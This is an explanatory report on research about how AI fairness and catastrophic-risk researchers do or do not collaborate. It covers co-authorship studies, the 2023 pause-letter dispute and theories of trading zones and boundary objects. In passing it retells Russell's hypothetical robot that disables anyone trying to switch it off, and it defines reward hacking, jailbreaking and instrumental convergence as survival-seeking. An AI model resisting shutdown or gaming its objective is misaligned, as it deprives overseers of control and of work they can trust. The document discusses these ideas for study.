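# What team-science research shows about joint work between AI fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers

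## What do the two research communities work on, and what is team science?

Fairness researchers study discrimination, unequal outcomes and accountability in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Catastrophic-risk researchers study how to prevent very large harms from AI, including harms caused by people losing control of a system or misusing it. Members of both fields object to companies building AI with few constraints, but the two groups seldom write papers together. Team science is research by people who depend on one another's work. A fairly young field called the science of team science examines why such collaborations succeed or fail.

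Much of the literature calls AI fairness research "AI ethics" and catastrophic-risk research "AI safety", but neither label is precise. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, including a study of a biased hiring tool. They argue that this definition, though appealing, does not fit well with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. Engineers who certify autonomous vehicles also use the word "safety", but the term "catastrophic-risk research" excludes them. Francis Rhys Ward, in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), described these engineers as an older community that sets requirements for a real system and gathers evidence that the system meets them.

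### Fairness research

The field's best-known conference, FAccT (short for fairness, accountability and transparency), grew out of a 2014 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the workshop notice, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers pointed to growing anxiety about machine learning in employment, health care, education and policing, and cited a White House review from the same year that warned that decisions based on "big data" could have discriminatory effects. By February 2018 the workshops had become a conference at New York University's law school, with more than 450 people expected (FAccT, 2018) and research from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. According to FAccT's historical note, the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, in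 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. Another venue, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), also began in 2018.

FAccT (2026) received 985 full papers for its latest meeting, about a fifth more than the year before, and accepted 325. Evaluation was the main focus of 115 accepted papers, followed by people's experiences of computing systems with 78. Only 32, about a tenth, were mainly about developing and deploying systems, so the field leans towards examining what others have built.

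In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that some subjects appeared almost entirely in fairness research. These included racial disparity, facial recognition, recourse (a person's means of challenging or changing an automated decision), and participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to shape it.

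For a fairness researcher, the typical failure of an AI system is an unequal outcome for a group of people. Suppose a bank's software rejects creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. The software may be predicting repayment from past records, as the bank asked, but those records may reflect decades of unequal lending. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, explain that fairness researchers attribute such failures to a whole social and technical system that encodes historical inequities and repeats them at scale. On this view, correcting the code may not be enough, so the field also proposes changes to institutions and regulation.

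### Catastrophic-risk research

Catastrophic-risk research started largely outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a critical piece of journalism from a publication whose main funder also pays for AI safety work, the field grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised its most famous thought experiment in 2003, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to work on such problems. The same year a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which, in Roytburg and Miller's account, turned philosophical worries into a technical agenda. Its five problems were:

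- harmful side effects
- reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective while missing its point
- oversight of systems whose work people cannot check in full
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without doing damage along the way
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, shaped the field and still funds much of it. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, name effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as the three ideas that drew several communities together. Web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions then spread those ideas. Transformer reported that one funder, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since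 January 2024.

Catastrophic-risk research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. For fairness papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could use the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. For catastrophic-risk papers, they had to extend an existing dataset with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites. Many catastrophic-risk researchers work at AI companies or non-profits and post results on preprint servers or on two web forums, LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum, partly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in work on the newest models. But work published this way gets less scrutiny from outsiders. Members of the two communities also may not agree on what a finished piece of research looks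 like, which is a mundane but probably real obstacle to joint work.

The typical failure in this field is a system that pursues the wrong goal. Ward's University of York post retells Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot will disable anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Alignment, the largest technical part of the field, is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment in this sense does not by itself address misuse, where the system carries out a user's terrible intentions. Fairness researchers object that the definition leaves out other people the system affects, such as the person whom the bank's software turned down. In Roytburg and Miller's account, the fairness tradition treats alignment as a question about whose values and interests the objective represents.

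The fields also differ in timing, with fairness researchers mostly studying harms that have already happened and catastrophic-risk researchers mostly trying to anticipate harms from more capable systems. The organisers of FAccT exclude work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns" in their call for papers for the 2027 meeting. What counts as purely hypothetical is open to argument, since an experiment on a present-day model is not hypothetical even if the experimenter is mainly worried about its successors. The organisers also invite papers on "value alignment and human feedback" and on sociotechnical approaches to AI safety, which consider a system together with its social setting. The rule therefore excludes part of catastrophic-risk research, perhaps a large part, but not all of it.

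### Reward specification and evaluation

Two technical tasks come up often in both fields. The first is reward specification, which means defining the objective that developers train a system to achieve. Developers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they choose something they can measure, and the system gets good at that. For example, a social media company wants to show people things they like and uses clicks as the measure. Some critics argue that the feed then learns to push people towards extremes because extreme tastes are easier to predict.

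A catastrophic-risk researcher looking at the feed worries about what a far more capable system would do to raise its score. A fairness researcher is more likely to ask who chose clicks as the goal, and which groups that choice harms. Both need a better way to turn what people value into what a system optimises. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the shared focus on learning human values, preferences and reward models "perhaps the most striking overlap" between the fields. A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model.

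Evaluation is testing what a system does and working out what the result means. In a driving test, for example, an examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and draws a conclusion about years of driving. The conclusion can be wrong because the candidate drove badly that day, or because the examiner can learn little in a quiet suburb about how the candidate would drive on a motorway at night.

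Fairness researchers need evaluation because a single case often doesn't reveal unequal treatment. A rejected loan applicant, for example, cannot tell that the bank's software rejects a whole neighbourhood too often without an audit of many decisions. Catastrophic-risk researchers need evaluation because they want to prevent harm, so they have to know before release whether a model would help someone make a weapon or would escape its developers' control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers in both fields about the same defects in benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), such as test questions that leak into training data and metrics that do not suit the ability being tested. The fields use evaluation for different purposes, however. Catastrophic-risk researchers test for robustness, misuse and dangerous capabilities, while fairness researchers test for equitable outcomes, and FAccT's description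 of evaluation also includes a system's cultural, environmental and economic effects.

### Team science

Researchers whose subjects overlap still need to know how to work together, which is what studies of team science examine. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a consensus report from the body that advises the United States on science, defines team science as "collaborative, interdependent research conducted by more than one individual". The report distinguishes taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is the research itself, such as designing an experiment or analysing data. A group of excellent researchers can do this well and still fail at teamwork, which is the work that makes joint research possible: explaining difficult ideas to one another, coordinating, and finding out what colleagues know.

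Projects that cross disciplines differ in how far they combine each discipline's contribution. In multidisciplinary work, the contributions are added together but stay separate. The researchers keep their own methods and theories, and may work alone, in parallel or in sequence, meeting occasionally to exchange results. Integration means combining the concepts, methods or data of several fields into one result. The National Academies committee calls work that aims at this "interdisciplinary", and reserves "transdisciplinary" for work that also advances the disciplines' own theories, often with partners from outside research. Researchers use these terms inconsistently, as the committee admits, and its own short definition of interdisciplinary research allows for concepts that are merely "juxtaposed". A rough test is more useful than the terms. If the result could be split in two and each half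 returned to its own field with nothing lost, the work is not integrated.

A report on a chatbot might have one chapter on stereotypes in its answers and another on whether it helps people make weapons. That report is multidisciplinary, because each chapter can stand alone. Roytburg and Miller propose something closer to integration, a benchmark on which a model would have to resist jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and satisfy fairness constraints between groups at the same time. If such a benchmark only produced two scores, each score could stand alone too. It would pass the rough test if researchers used it to find out, for example, whether a filter against dangerous requests also refuses harmless questions more often when they come from speakers of a particular dialect. Neither field could answer that with only its own half of the benchmark. Multidisciplinary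 work is not inferior, since it requires less coordination and two good chapters are sometimes what the reader needs.

The science of team science held its first conference in 2010 (Cuddy, Hartstein and Sweeney, 2025, *Insights on the science of team science*), but research on cooperation in science grew out of two older traditions. In the first, historians and sociologists of science reconstruct or observe how researchers work together. This tradition produced ideas such as the trading zone, a setting where groups with different beliefs coordinate locally. In the second, quantitative researchers count papers, authors and citations to find patterns across thousands of teams. More recent researchers have added surveys and experiments, many of them modelled on the psychology of teams in other workplaces.

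These approaches can establish different things. An ethnographer who spends a long time with a team can explain why a practice worked or failed there, and can notice power relations and unspoken norms that surveys don't cover. Molldrem and Wooten (2026), in *Interpretive ethnographic studies and in-depth qualitative research*, argue that the field undervalues this kind of evidence. They cite a review in which more than 75% of the articles used archival data and no more than 10% used qualitative methods. A study of publication records can show how common a pattern is, which ethnography cannot, but it tends to miss projects that never published anything, and those would most interest a reader who wants to understand failure.

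Quantitative researchers also have trouble measuring success. *Measuring quality and outcomes of research collaborations*, a 2019 review, found 89 measures of what collaborations produce, only 16 of which came with any evidence of reliability. Many of the measures were simple counts of products such as papers. A joint project on AI could look successful by such a count even if nobody in either field used its results.

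Almost no one has studied teams that mix fairness researchers and catastrophic-risk researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare the two fields' writing and leave the communities themselves to sociologists and anthropologists, who have studied catastrophic-risk research only partially and fairness research hardly at all. The National Academies committee found few medium or large studies even of science teams in general, because funding is scarce and scientists are busy and often reluctant to be studied. The committee filled gaps with research on teams in business and health care.

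Most advice for a joint AI project has thus been extended twice, first from other kinds of team to science teams, and then from science teams in fields such as medicine to AI researchers. The second extension seems less reliable. Members of a cancer research team may quarrel about methods but still agree that cancer is the problem, whereas fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers disagree partly about which harms deserve attention. Nobody has yet tested how well the usual advice on communication and leadership works when a team has that kind of disagreement.

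## How separate are the two communities?

Two studies, each covering several thousand papers, have measured the gap between fairness research and catastrophic-risk research. They leave little doubt that the gap exists, but its size is much less certain, because both studies rely on rough labels and one of the most striking numbers would be nearly the same if the two fields mixed freely.

### Who writes with whom

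Roytburg and Miller's study, released in December 2025, began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, covering 2020 to 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The other three were FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for AI safety and 102 for AI ethics and kept every paper that matched at least one. In a test, the safety list wrongly matched 41% of papers from outside its field, and the ethics list 56%, so they also had a language model remove papers whose main topic was something else. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. This filtering left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

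Roytburg and Miller built a network from these papers. Each point is an author with at least two papers in the collection (4,564 people), and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of lines that join two authors from the same field. It was 83.1%. If the fields were equal in size and authors chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50%, so this looks like strong separation.

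Part of that figure comes from the method, though. Each author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, including co-authored ones, so a professor and a student who publish only with each other will always get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, and the real homophily was well above that in the shuffled versions. But shuffling also breaks the link the method creates between co-authors' labels, so the check cannot show how much of the 83.1% comes from that link.

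The labels themselves are crude. Each paper gets a score:

score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, a paper that scores 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". Authors are scored the same way, on all their papers together. Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, but 51% of authors in the network are, while 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics. The 51% probably overstates how many regular authors work on both subjects. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a fairness researcher who mentions validating a method can get a safety match by accident, and the chance of this grows with the number of papers they write.

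The 83.1% homophily figure is also hard to reconcile with a network in which half the authors are mixed. Under these rules, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, since that paper would have to contain keywords from neither list. If Roytburg and Miller had left out the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%. They probably put each mixed author on the side that author leaned towards, because their figures for each field fit exactly if every author is on one side or the other. Of the lines that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics authors is 68.2%. For every line that crosses between the fields, those percentages imply about 2.77 lines within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and 4.91 out of 5.91 is 83.1%. In that case, two people who each do some of both could count as a within-field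 pair. Roytburg and Miller's statement that four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is too strong.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the two fields rely on brokers, the people who connect them. They traced every shortest path, meaning the smallest chain of co-authors, from a safety author to an ethics author, and found that 58.0% ran through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, or about 46 people. They concluded that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a small elite.

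With shuffled labels, however, the same top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths. Shuffling changes only who counts as safety and who counts as ethics and leaves the network as it is, so almost any division of these authors into two groups would make the groups look dependent on a few brokers. The top 5% carry 88.1% of paths with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share that ran through the top 1% fell to zero with both real and shuffled labels. The extra concentration between the fields is real but small, about five percentage points for the top 1%. Most of the dependence on hubs comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

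A smaller study suggests that catastrophic-risk research also depends on a few people to connect its own researchers. Anna Thieser and a colleague, both doctoral students in social science, mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which they had hand-picked as the field's canon. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had several affiliations across their papers, yet this group made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who lie on the most paths between other people. The sample is small, and one reader of the draft estimated that adding papers from fellowship programmes alone would bring it to 400 or 500. Since the map covers only one of the two fields, it cannot measure the distance between them.

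Roytburg and Miller's third measure is the share of author pairs that a chain of a given length can connect. Within five steps, a chain of co-authors links 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, whereas random labels would give 21.5%. This is better evidence of a gap, because the comparison with chance is built in. The breakdown by field complicates it:

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
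|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is slightly easier to link to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics authors are loosely connected, perhaps because they come from so many disciplines, and that lowers any figure that involves them. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average within-field pair is too small to distinguish from chance. The three-step row best supports the idea of a divide, since cross-field pairs there are harder to connect than pairs within either field. That row probably also matters most in practice, because a co-author's co-author's co-author might plausibly make an introduction, while someone five steps away is a stranger.

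The network is built from 6,442 conference papers. About a fifth came from FAccT and AIES and a third from natural language processing conferences, so many authors are general AI researchers who sometimes write on these topics. The network leaves out preprints and forum posts, where many catastrophic-risk researchers publish. Those researchers are probably further from fairness research than the conference authors are, so the actual gap between the communities could be wider than it appears in the network.

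### What the papers do with the other field's ideas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at texts instead of authors. Their study first appeared in March 2026, and they revised it substantially that October. They gave each of their papers two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how seriously a paper takes up the other field's positions. Integration is how far it joins the concerns of both fields, and a paper gets the top score if it builds a framing, method or proposal that serves both. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low. The combinations give four modes of engagement, and after dropping 19 papers without a full text, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had these totals:

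| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

In compartmentalised coexistence, a researcher discusses both fields' concerns without engaging with the other field's arguments. In critical bridging, the researcher connects the concerns and openly states where the fields disagree. In radical confrontation, the researcher rejects the other field's framing outright, as when fairness researchers argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

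Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they measure it only by low scores. A paper about skin tone and camera software has no particular reason to discuss loss of control, yet it still counts as disengaged. The 95.4% figure therefore measures a lack of discussion, which is probably not deliberate in most cases. About 75% of fairness papers and 60% of catastrophic-risk papers never refer to the other field, and the rest rarely do more than mention it in passing.

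Open hostility is much rarer in the research literature than the public quarrel would suggest, appearing in 32 of more than 3,500 papers. Fairness researchers wrote 26 of those 32, while catastrophic-risk researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. This difference doesn't necessarily reflect goodwill on one side and resentment on the other. Critics of a field have to discuss it to criticise it, but a researcher who thinks the other field unimportant can ignore it and would be counted here as disengaged.

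A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from those it had classified as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is modest. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons justified. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these values are weaker evidence than the first two because the researchers had by then seen the model's reasons.

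The check on the disengaged papers is also weak. Even if the 100 random papers had contained no mistakes, up to 3% of the papers the model classed as disengaged could still be misclassified. That would be about 100 papers, more than the 59 bridging papers in the study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work labeled "sociotechnical AI safety", which they call a natural candidate for bridging. So 59 could easily be an undercount, though probably not by enough to make bridging common.

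The 59 papers cluster on values. About 31% deal with moral reasoning and about 25% with reward modelling, compared with 10% of disengaged papers for each topic. They typically apply a technique from catastrophic-risk research, such as a reward model, to a question from fairness research, such as whose values a system should follow. The two fields also argue over reward specification. Of the confrontation papers, 37.5% deal with reward modelling, and these papers express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target for a system to pursue.

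None of the 59 papers addresses robustness to attacks or unfamiliar conditions. About 20% of disengaged papers do, and at that rate about 12 of the 59 would. The pattern extends to most technical work. Nearly half of the bridging papers discuss discrimination as a risk, a larger share than among disengaged papers, but papers in all three rare modes are less likely to offer methods for measuring or reducing unfair outcomes. The groups are small, so that last difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, many researchers who engage with the other community write about fairness without doing fairness research.

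Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model to sort the 163 papers in the rare modes by theme. The most common theme was what evidence a safety claim needs, which appeared in about 75% of the fairness papers and 76% of the catastrophic-risk papers. But evaluation and benchmarking came up in 67% of coexistence papers, 49% of bridging papers and 34% of confrontation papers, so researchers tend to put the two fields' tests side by side without combining them. In the same analysis, authors endorsed a risk or remedy about 71% of the time, accepted it with conditions 26% of the time and contested it just over 1% of the time. Nobody checked this second round of sorting against independent human judgements, so these percentages are less reliable than the counts of the four modes.

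### What the counts leave out

The results of both studies depend on where they draw the border between the fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people often define AI safety, explicitly or by implication, as concerned only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. But the systematic review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found a large body of safety work on practical problems in current systems, including interpretability and resistance to deliberate attacks. Roytburg and Miller's keywords are closer to this broader definition. Many of their "safety" authors would probably not call themselves catastrophic-risk researchers, and they may not object to fairness research.

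Co-authorship also captures only one kind of contact. Researchers learn from people they never publish with, by reading or reviewing their papers or arguing with them at workshops. Roytburg and Miller accept that their findings measure social and institutional separation and do not rule out an exchange of ideas. Thieser decided against using citations to measure contact because a citation can be praise or complaint, whereas a shared byline publicly acknowledges joint work.

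A more basic problem is that neither study compares its results with other fields. Nobody knows whether 95.4% disengagement is high, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not run the same analysis on two other neighbouring fields. Robotics and database researchers presumably don't cite each other much either, and that isn't considered a sign of a rift. Thieser has considered adding a comparison with another area of computer science, which would help with the same problem within catastrophic-risk research.

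Finally, the counts don't show why the two communities are separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding, lobbying and social differences, which they did not study, may be the main causes of confrontation. Ordinary working conditions, such as separate departments and deadlines, probably keep apart many researchers who have no objection to one another.

### The pause letter

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints lie behind the separation, though they did not test whether either keeps people from collaborating. Some fairness researchers make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that worry about unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from people AI systems already harm. The complaint against fairness researchers is that their calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. In March 2023 the first complaint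 became a public dispute that brought out most of what divides the groups.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. Its first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper on the harms of large language models.

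Nine days later, Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had recommended themselves, but objected to nearly all of the letter's surrounding argument.

One objection was about evidence. Gebru and colleagues focused on identifiable people, such as workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and immigrants facing automated border controls. They regarded "powerful digital minds" as imaginary, and argued that such language exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. The Future of Life Institute replied to the charge of hype in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), saying it was assuming that human-level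 AI was possible and might come sooner than many expected. It admitted that it could be wrong, but thought the stakes justified acting anyway. The two sides disagreed about how much weight to give reasoned forecasts compared with documented cases. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, which weakens the complaint about exaggerated abilities but not the one about responsibility.

The two sides also disagreed about the timing of harms. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI systems, and listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This is slightly unfair, since the institute did ask whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda or automate away all the jobs. But it presented these as future choices, and the letter does not discuss the exploitation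 of workers or the theft of data. In a reply published on the same day as the statement, the institute listed discrimination and bias among its concerns and said that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". Gebru and colleagues were worried about attention, though, and problems that are compatible in principle can still compete for press coverage.

Their political objection was more fundamental. Both groups thought that unelected technology executives should not decide the future of AI. Gebru and colleagues added that academics should not decide it either and that immigrants, artists, gig workers and others whom the systems affect should have a say. They also said the institute subscribed to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. Co-authors can accept different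 forecasts more easily than an accusation that one of them holds dangerous views.

The institute's funding made this worse. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identified the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put its 2021 contribution at about €3.5 million, the largest on the institute's list. Elon Musk had also signed the letter. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four critics, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. A donor's identity affects whether a critic will want to put her name to an argument, though it doesn't make the argument false.

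Many people who signed the letter were not focused on distant catastrophe. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, the concentration of power and the environment, and many of these resembled the critics' own concerns. The sample is small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of others who signed, but it does show that a signature did not reliably indicate what someone believed.

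Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argued in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024) that the two-camp picture is in many ways inaccurate but still affects whom people feel able to trust and work with. They suggest that some researchers who agree with the other side keep quiet because they think no one else in their camp does. A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The survey covered AI experts in general, so it cannot show what fairness researchers think,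 but if they are similar, some of the distance between the two communities comes from unfamiliarity with catastrophic-risk ideas.

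## How can research groups cooperate without agreeing?

Reading more of each other's work would bring the two communities somewhat closer, but it would probably not settle who should decide what AI is for, or which harms matter most. There would be very little joint research if it required agreement on these questions. Historians and sociologists have studied many groups that worked together for years while disagreeing about what they were doing. They explain this cooperation in three main ways. The groups may share a working language (trading zones), use the same things (boundary objects), or rely on people who are unusually fluent in the other group's language (interactional expertise).

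### Trading zones

In the 1960s the philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists on opposite sides of a scientific revolution can use the same word for different things and have no neutral language for comparing their theories. Philosophers call such theories incommensurable. The standard example is mass, which stays the same at any speed in Newton's physics but increases with speed in early accounts of Einstein's. On a strict reading of Kuhn, an experiment could not decide between two theories of mass, because each side would be measuring something different.

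Peter Galison's *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, points out that physicists cooperated despite disagreeing about theory. In the early 1900s Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein held different theories of the electron. Abraham and Lorentz thought its mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field, while Einstein began from the behaviour of clocks and rulers. Experimenters measured the mass of fast electrons by deflecting them with electric and magnetic fields, and all four theorists accepted that the results were relevant to their theories. Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon his hypothesis, while Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work well.

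Galison found a similar problem among physicists of the same period. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers each have their own journals and conferences, and they often disagree about what exists and what counts as evidence for it. By Kuhn's criteria they are separate communities, so they should hardly be able to talk to each other either.

Galison's solution came from anthropologists who study trade. In Colombia's Cauca Valley, some peasants believed that a banknote could secretly receive a baptism meant for a child and would then return to its owner with other notes. The landowners thought of money in the ordinary commercial way. A peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, because the two only had to agree on the exchange. This kind of local coordination happens in a trading zone, and *Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) calls the key idea "incomplete coordination".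 Two people can swap a salt shaker for a statuette even if one regards the statuette as sacred and the other likes how it looks.

Galison's best-known scientific case is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the United States developed radar during the Second World War. It began in late 1940 in room 4-133, where staff sat according to the part of the radar set they worked on, whatever their profession. An engineer who had recorded sound for the film studio MGM shared a corner with a physicist from Yale. One experimental physicist complained that seminars left out too much detail and that people did not read the reports. He wanted physicists to work side by side in the same group. By the end of the war the laboratory employed 3,900 people.

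The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger had to give the engineers results they could use in their calculations. Ordinary circuit theory fails for microwaves because their wavelength is about the size of the components, so the energy radiates away. Physicists could describe what happened inside a microwave device with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but solving them for each new device was hard. Engineers had long simplified calculations about complicated parts such as loudspeakers by replacing each part with a simple imaginary circuit that had the same inputs and outputs, ignoring what happened inside. Schwinger's group began to do the same for microwaves. They worked out the fields and expressed the result as an "equivalent circuit", which the engineers could combine with others using ordinary algebra.

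Galison insists that the two groups were not translating existing ideas, because the new circuit elements had not belonged to either group's earlier practice. The exchange also changed the physicists. After the war, Schwinger applied the engineers' approach to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact, which had been producing infinite answers. He put the details he could not calculate into a few parameters and concentrated on what an experiment would measure. This approach became part of renormalisation, one of the main achievements of postwar physics, and Schwinger credited it to his radar work.

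Galison borrows three terms from linguistics to describe the languages that develop in trading zones. A jargon is a small set of shared terms for a particular job. A pidgin is a simplified language that has enough structure for regular trade but is nobody's native tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. Galison's example of a scientific pidgin is a 1964 textbook in which two theorists gave experimenters the rules for calculating particle collisions and left most of the proofs for a second volume. Biochemistry is a creole because students now train in it from the start, without having to come to it from biology or chemistry.

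Not every jargon develops this far. Some Korean-English pidgins from the Korean War disappeared when the fighting stopped, and "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists and engineers hoped to build after 1945, more or less disappeared too. Galison speculates that a pidgin lasts longer when three or more groups use it, because no single group can then absorb it back into its own language.

A war held the radar laboratory together, so it is a doubtful model for academics who are free to ignore one another. Galison's later essay describes a case without that pressure. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists (physicists who model particles as tiny vibrating strings) were both counting curves of a certain type on the same geometrical surface. Neither group understood the other's methods. For curves of the third degree, the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375.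 Then the mathematicians found an error in their computer program, corrected it, and got the physicists' number. After this agreement, the two groups went on to joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes. They wanted different things from each other, but they shared a question with one right answer that both could recognise.

### Boundary objects

Galison's physicists and engineers had to talk to each other a great deal. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, where many of the participants hardly needed to. Annie Alexander founded and funded the museum, which opened in 1908, and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director.

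Grinnell wanted evidence for a theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection, so he needed detailed records from the same places over many years. Alexander had little interest in the theory and wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped to play a part in serious science. Trappers wanted money, and the university wanted funding and prestige. They still built a research collection together, and Alexander alone contributed more than 20,000 specimens to it.

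Star and Griesemer explain this partly through boundary objects, which are flexible enough to meet each group's needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise. Groups treat the object loosely when they share it and give it a much more definite structure in their own work. The museum had four types:

- **Repositories** are indexed collections, such as the museum itself. People can take what they need without negotiating over what it is for.
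- **Ideal types** are descriptions vague enough to fit many cases. A species is one, since no single specimen matches it exactly.
- **Coincident boundaries** give groups the same outline with different contents. Collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, and the biologists filled in the same outline with ecological zones.
- **Standardised forms** make information from scattered places comparable. Collectors filled in the same form for every animal they caught.

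Star and Griesemer give standard methods as much credit as the objects. A dead mouse is of little use to an ecologist who doesn't know where and when it was caught, so Grinnell wrote precise instructions for preserving, labelling and taking notes, down to the punctuation. He told collectors to record even details that seemed worthless. The rules were strict, but an amateur could follow them without learning any evolutionary theory. Differences over theory seldom came up because the rules covered how to do the work, not why. Grinnell also had to avoid asking for too much, because people were collecting on camping trips or for cash. Alexander complained that one trapper kept breaking skulls by hitting the animals on the head and resented the extra care she wanted in the skinning.

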